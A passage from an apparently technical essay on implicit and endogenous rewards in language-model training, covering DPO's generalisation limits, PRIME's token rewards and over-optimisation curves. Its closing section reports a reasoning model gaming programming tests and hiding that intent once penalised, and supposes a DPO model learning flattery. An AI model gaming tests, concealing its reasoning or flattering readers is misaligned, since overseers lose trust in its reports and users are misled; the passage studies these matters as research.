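A second theorem bounds how far a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward falls short of the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to H, compared with H² for the original model. The new policy maximises the endogenous reward alone, so it answers each prompt with the original model's most probable answer. Three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. If the objective also included the bonus for varied answers that is assumed in deriving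 the reward, the original model would already be optimal and training would change nothing. The improvement therefore comes from concentrating probability on answers that were already likely under the original model, not from new information. Li and colleagues show that repeating the procedure brings no further gain.

In initial experiments, this kind of training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an accuracy of 70.2%, about the same as the best trained reward model in the comparison (70.1%). Its accuracy was high on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but much lower on mathematics (56.7%) and programming (53.2%), and only 49.4% on the hardest pairs.

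These scores answer the triviality objection, since a model's log-probabilities need not agree with anyone's judgement. But the RM-Bench experiment used a model already trained to follow instructions, so it can't show how much of the agreement comes from pretraining, as the inverse reinforcement learning account would suggest, and how much from the later training.

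## Does the implicit reward behave like a reward?

DPO's implicit reward behaves like a reward in most respects. Researchers can use it to rank new answers, label pairs for further training and guide reinforcement learning. Too much DPO can also make a model worse, as can too much training against a separate reward model. But the implicit reward is often inaccurate for answers in unfamiliar wording, and a wide margin in implicit reward between better and worse answers is a poor predictor of how well a model writes.

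### Does it rank new answers correctly?

A separate reward model can start from the same network as DPO and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The two then differ only in how they compute the score. The separate model reads the prompt and the whole answer, then takes the inner product of the final hidden state and a learned vector. The implicit reward, β · log(π / π_ref), sums the changes in the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens relative to the reference model and multiplies the sum by β.

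Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with a separately trained reward model, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The separate model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs, so neither had a clear advantage there. It was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments on the other datasets, but the differences were modest, with a reported mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a largest drop of 7%, apparently relative to the separate model.

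Two other tests with the 2-billion-parameter model changed the prompts and the answers separately. In the first, the model learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts were of the same kind as in training, but a different language model had written the answers. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both tests.

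*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a model can learn to rank answers correctly by implicit reward without learning to write good ones. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability, but the implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / β). If δ and β are both 1, a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts could rank every answer correctly and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a million.

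The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to tell real cycles from false ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the separate model 98.0%, but the model with the implicit reward never produced a correct cycle. The idea that judging is easier than writing may still explain why some DPO models write worse answers, but it doesn't explain why their implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

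The paper's explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens in an answer. Suppose the chosen answer is Yes, with hidden state (2, 1), and the rejected answer is No, with hidden state (−2, 1). A training step moves the separate model's vector in the direction of their difference, (4, 0). If the hidden state is (1, 1) after Sure and (−1, 1) after Never, a step of size 1 raises the score of Sure by 4 and lowers that of Never by 4. The separate model now ranks these two answers correctly, although neither was in the training data.

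If the hidden states stay fixed, training on the pair Yes and No leaves the implicit reward no better than chance at ranking Sure and Never. The difference between the log-probabilities of Yes and No depends only on the vectors that the network uses to score those two tokens, so training changes only those vectors. The probabilities of Sure and Never then rise or fall by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal. The paper proves this for one-token answers and fixed hidden states.

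In real training, the implicit reward can rank answers less accurately than chance. Two words that could fill the same place compete for probability, so making one more likely can make the other less likely even if they mean the same. To test this, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. The implicit rewards and the separate reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. In effect, the implicit rewards had learned to prefer disagreement when the answers were reworded.

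The effect was weaker with ordinary preference data. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds each.

| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |
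| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and programming | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The separate models did better when the wording changed, but after training on chat, the implicit rewards were 9.9 points more accurate on mathematics and programming. Lin and colleagues did not test either subject, so this advantage qualifies their conclusion. The later paper does not establish why the implicit rewards were more accurate there.

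The dependence on wording comes from how DPO computes its reward, so it could put DPO at a disadvantage to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model at any model size. The separate reward models' scores also varied more, even after the researchers corrected for scale. This greater variation should help reinforcement learning, whose gradient vanishes when rewards barely vary.

### Does a larger margin mean a better model?

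Researchers often plot the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers during DPO, but a wider margin between them does not necessarily mean a better model. Training the dialogue model of Padovani and colleagues on synthetic pairs produced a wider margin than training it on real pairs, but improved its test score far less. Comparing margins between runs with different values of β is also misleading, because β scales the margin.

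Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, doesn't have this problem, but it may be no better as a guide. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss falls linearly as the margin rises to 1, then stays at zero). They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

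With DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate of the summaries. With IPO the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss didn't predict the win rate either.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found a similar mismatch in mathematics, between choosing good solutions and producing them. It trained implicit reward models on right and wrong solutions, then used them to choose the best of several solutions to a new problem. The model trained with KTO was the worst at choosing but the only one whose own solutions improved.

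An explicit reward can mislead in the same way, as the teacher-confidence reward did in the dialogue experiment.

### Can the implicit reward train another model?

An implicit reward can replace a separate reward model as a source of labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes DICE, a method in which a DPO model generates new answers, ranks them by its own implicit reward and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO again, without new human labels. Two rounds of DICE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, by more than 8% for both starting models, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters. DICE was also competitive with separate reward models trained on the same original pairs.

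Lin and colleagues found less benefit in a smaller model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on its own answers, labelled by either its implicit reward or a separate reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4.

| Source of new labels | After the first DPO run | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
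| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Separate reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

The implicit reward added 1.0 point and the separate model added 3.8. DICE may have gained more because its models were larger or because it added two techniques that the paper calls critical. These experiments don't separate the effect of model size from that of the added techniques.

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own judgements. The formula for the best policy shows what happens under ideal conditions. Suppose the second round uses the DPO model as the reference model and its implicit reward as the reward, with the same β. The best policy is then proportional to

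π_DPO · (π_DPO / π_ref) = π_ref · (π_DPO / π_ref)²

Training once from the original reference model with half the β would give the same policy as the two rounds. In the earlier toy case, the first round raised the good answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, and the second raises it to 0.88. The extra round amplifies what the model has already learned, including its mistakes. In practice, it can also help by providing fresh answers to train on, which improved several methods in earlier experiments.

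### Scoring every token

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the implicit reward to tell reinforcement learning which parts of a solution to reinforce. Their method, PRIME, has a program that marks final answers and a second language model that spreads this feedback over the tokens. The second model starts as a copy of the policy, and each token's reward is

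β · log( π_φ(token) / π_ref(token) )

where π_φ is the second model and both probabilities depend on the text so far. The second model trains on the policy's latest solutions. If its token rewards for a solution add up to R, then σ(R) is its estimate of the chance that the solution is correct. With β = 0.05 and log-ratios that add up to 20, R is 1 and the estimate is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the program marks the solution correct and 1.31 if it marks it wrong. Nobody has to label individual steps.

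The policy generates four solutions to each problem and learns from both the program's marks and the token rewards. The baseline for each solution's mark is the average mark of the other three. If only one solution is correct, its advantage from the marks is 1 and each wrong solution's is −0.33. Adding the token rewards can then give tokens in the same solution different advantages, unlike in ordinary GRPO.

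Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model once with PRIME and once with the same algorithm using only the marks. The table gives the average score on seven tests of mathematics and programming.

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 28.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with marks only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

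After 240 steps, PRIME was ahead on six of the tests and level on the seventh. It reached the same training reward in about half the time, because it needed 40% as many steps, although each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531). Adding the token rewards also improved REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO.

This is good evidence that an implicit reward can guide reinforcement learning, but PRIME isn't reward-free, because the second model learns from the program's marks. PRIME also may not solve the main problem of a weak model. It discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, so it doesn't learn from those on which every attempt fails. The experiments used only 7-billion-parameter policies.

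PRIME worked best when the second model kept learning. Cui and colleagues also tried training this model on 500,000 additional examples beforehand and then freezing it. The frozen model was highly accurate at first but got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed. A copy of the starting policy gave every token a reward of zero at first, but it led to better results because it learned from the policy's current solutions. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise cites an analysis in which token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalised poorly.

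Adding up imperfect token or step rewards is also risky. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the errors accumulate and a policy can exploit steps whose rewards are too high. For example, if four steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.9, their sum is 2.2, which hides the bad step. The PURE method uses the lowest reward instead, so the steps up to and including the bad one receive −0.5 and the last step contributes nothing.

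### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy is over-optimised when further training improves its score on the measure used in training but makes its answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for separate reward models. A fixed "gold" model took the place of human judges and labelled the data for a second reward model, and the policy then trained against the second one. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score followed the curve

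gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score rises until the divergence reaches about 20, then declines, and is back at zero at about 148.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found curves of the same shape. They trained models of three sizes with seven values of β each and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as β decreased and the models moved further from the reference model. With weaker penalties (lower β), even the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse.

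The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the fit alone doesn't show that the two declines have the same cause.

With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than the 6.9-billion-parameter model did. It also won less often and began to decline almost at once. The larger model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. These results count against the idea that preference optimisation is safer for small models because it avoids reward hacking.

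The smallest model also relied more on answer length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted clearly more of the variation in DPO's implicit reward at 1 billion parameters than in the larger models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity learns simple features of the preferred answers, such as length, and applies them too widely. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only such feature.

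Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training on a finite set of pairs, which leaves most answers unconstrained. As the earlier example of an uncovered third answer showed, a policy can fit every pair and still write something else. To see whether this happens in training, they built a small artificial task in which a sequence of three-way choices stood in for the tokens of an answer. They trained a small network on a single preference pair, first with SFT on the preferred sequence and then with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

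The chosen answers seem to lose some probability as the model improves. On the summarisation task, win rates first rose as these answers became less likely than under the reference model, and fell only when their probability dropped further. Developers therefore can't detect over-optimisation just by checking whether the chosen answers have lost probability.

Some of these models peaked after a quarter of a pass, whereas the dialogue model made ten passes over its preference pairs. It may therefore have been over-optimised too, but its test on given replies could not show this.

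### Does a model trained this way pursue reward?

One can describe these results as reward hacking of the implicit reward instead of an explicit one, because any bad answer that DPO makes more likely than it was under the reference model has a positive implicit reward by definition. But PPO reinforces bad answers that the policy has tried and the reward model has overrated, whereas in offline DPO a bad answer gains probability as a side effect of changes to other answers.

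Neither failure shows that the model wants reward. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour, which doesn't imply that the trained model has reward as its goal. For example, a model rewarded for correct sums can learn to add without learning anything about the program that checks them.

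Turner's argument applies to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. A system that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action does pursue reward, because its designers built it to. A common reply to Turner is that a language model could also learn to pursue reward through ordinary training. If a model knows enough about how developers train and test models, aiming for a high score works on every task, including those where the scorer makes mistakes. Training could then reinforce that aim more than a narrower one, such as solving the task.

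Some evidence suggests that models reason about how they are scored. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a large reasoning model being trained on programming tasks sometimes wrote that it would make the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised such reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intention and continue cheating. This shows that a model can plan around a scorer, but its aim may have been to pass the tests rather than to get the reward. Its training also used an explicit reward, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to DPO.

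A DPO model doesn't maximise its implicit reward. In the two-answer toy case, the policy gives the good answer, with implicit reward 0.38, 73% of the time and the bad answer, with implicit reward −0.62, 27% of the time. Its average reward is 0.73 × 0.38 − 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.11. It could get 0.38 by always giving the good answer, but the loss trains it to match the strength of the preferences in the data.

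DPO could still produce a model that seeks approval. If annotators prefer flattering answers, training makes flattery more likely, and the model might learn the general rule of saying what the reader wants to hear. One could not tell from the loss or the implicit reward whether it had learned that rule or just a set of flattering phrases, but one could test this by telling the model that a particular reader dislikes flattery and checking whether its answers change.
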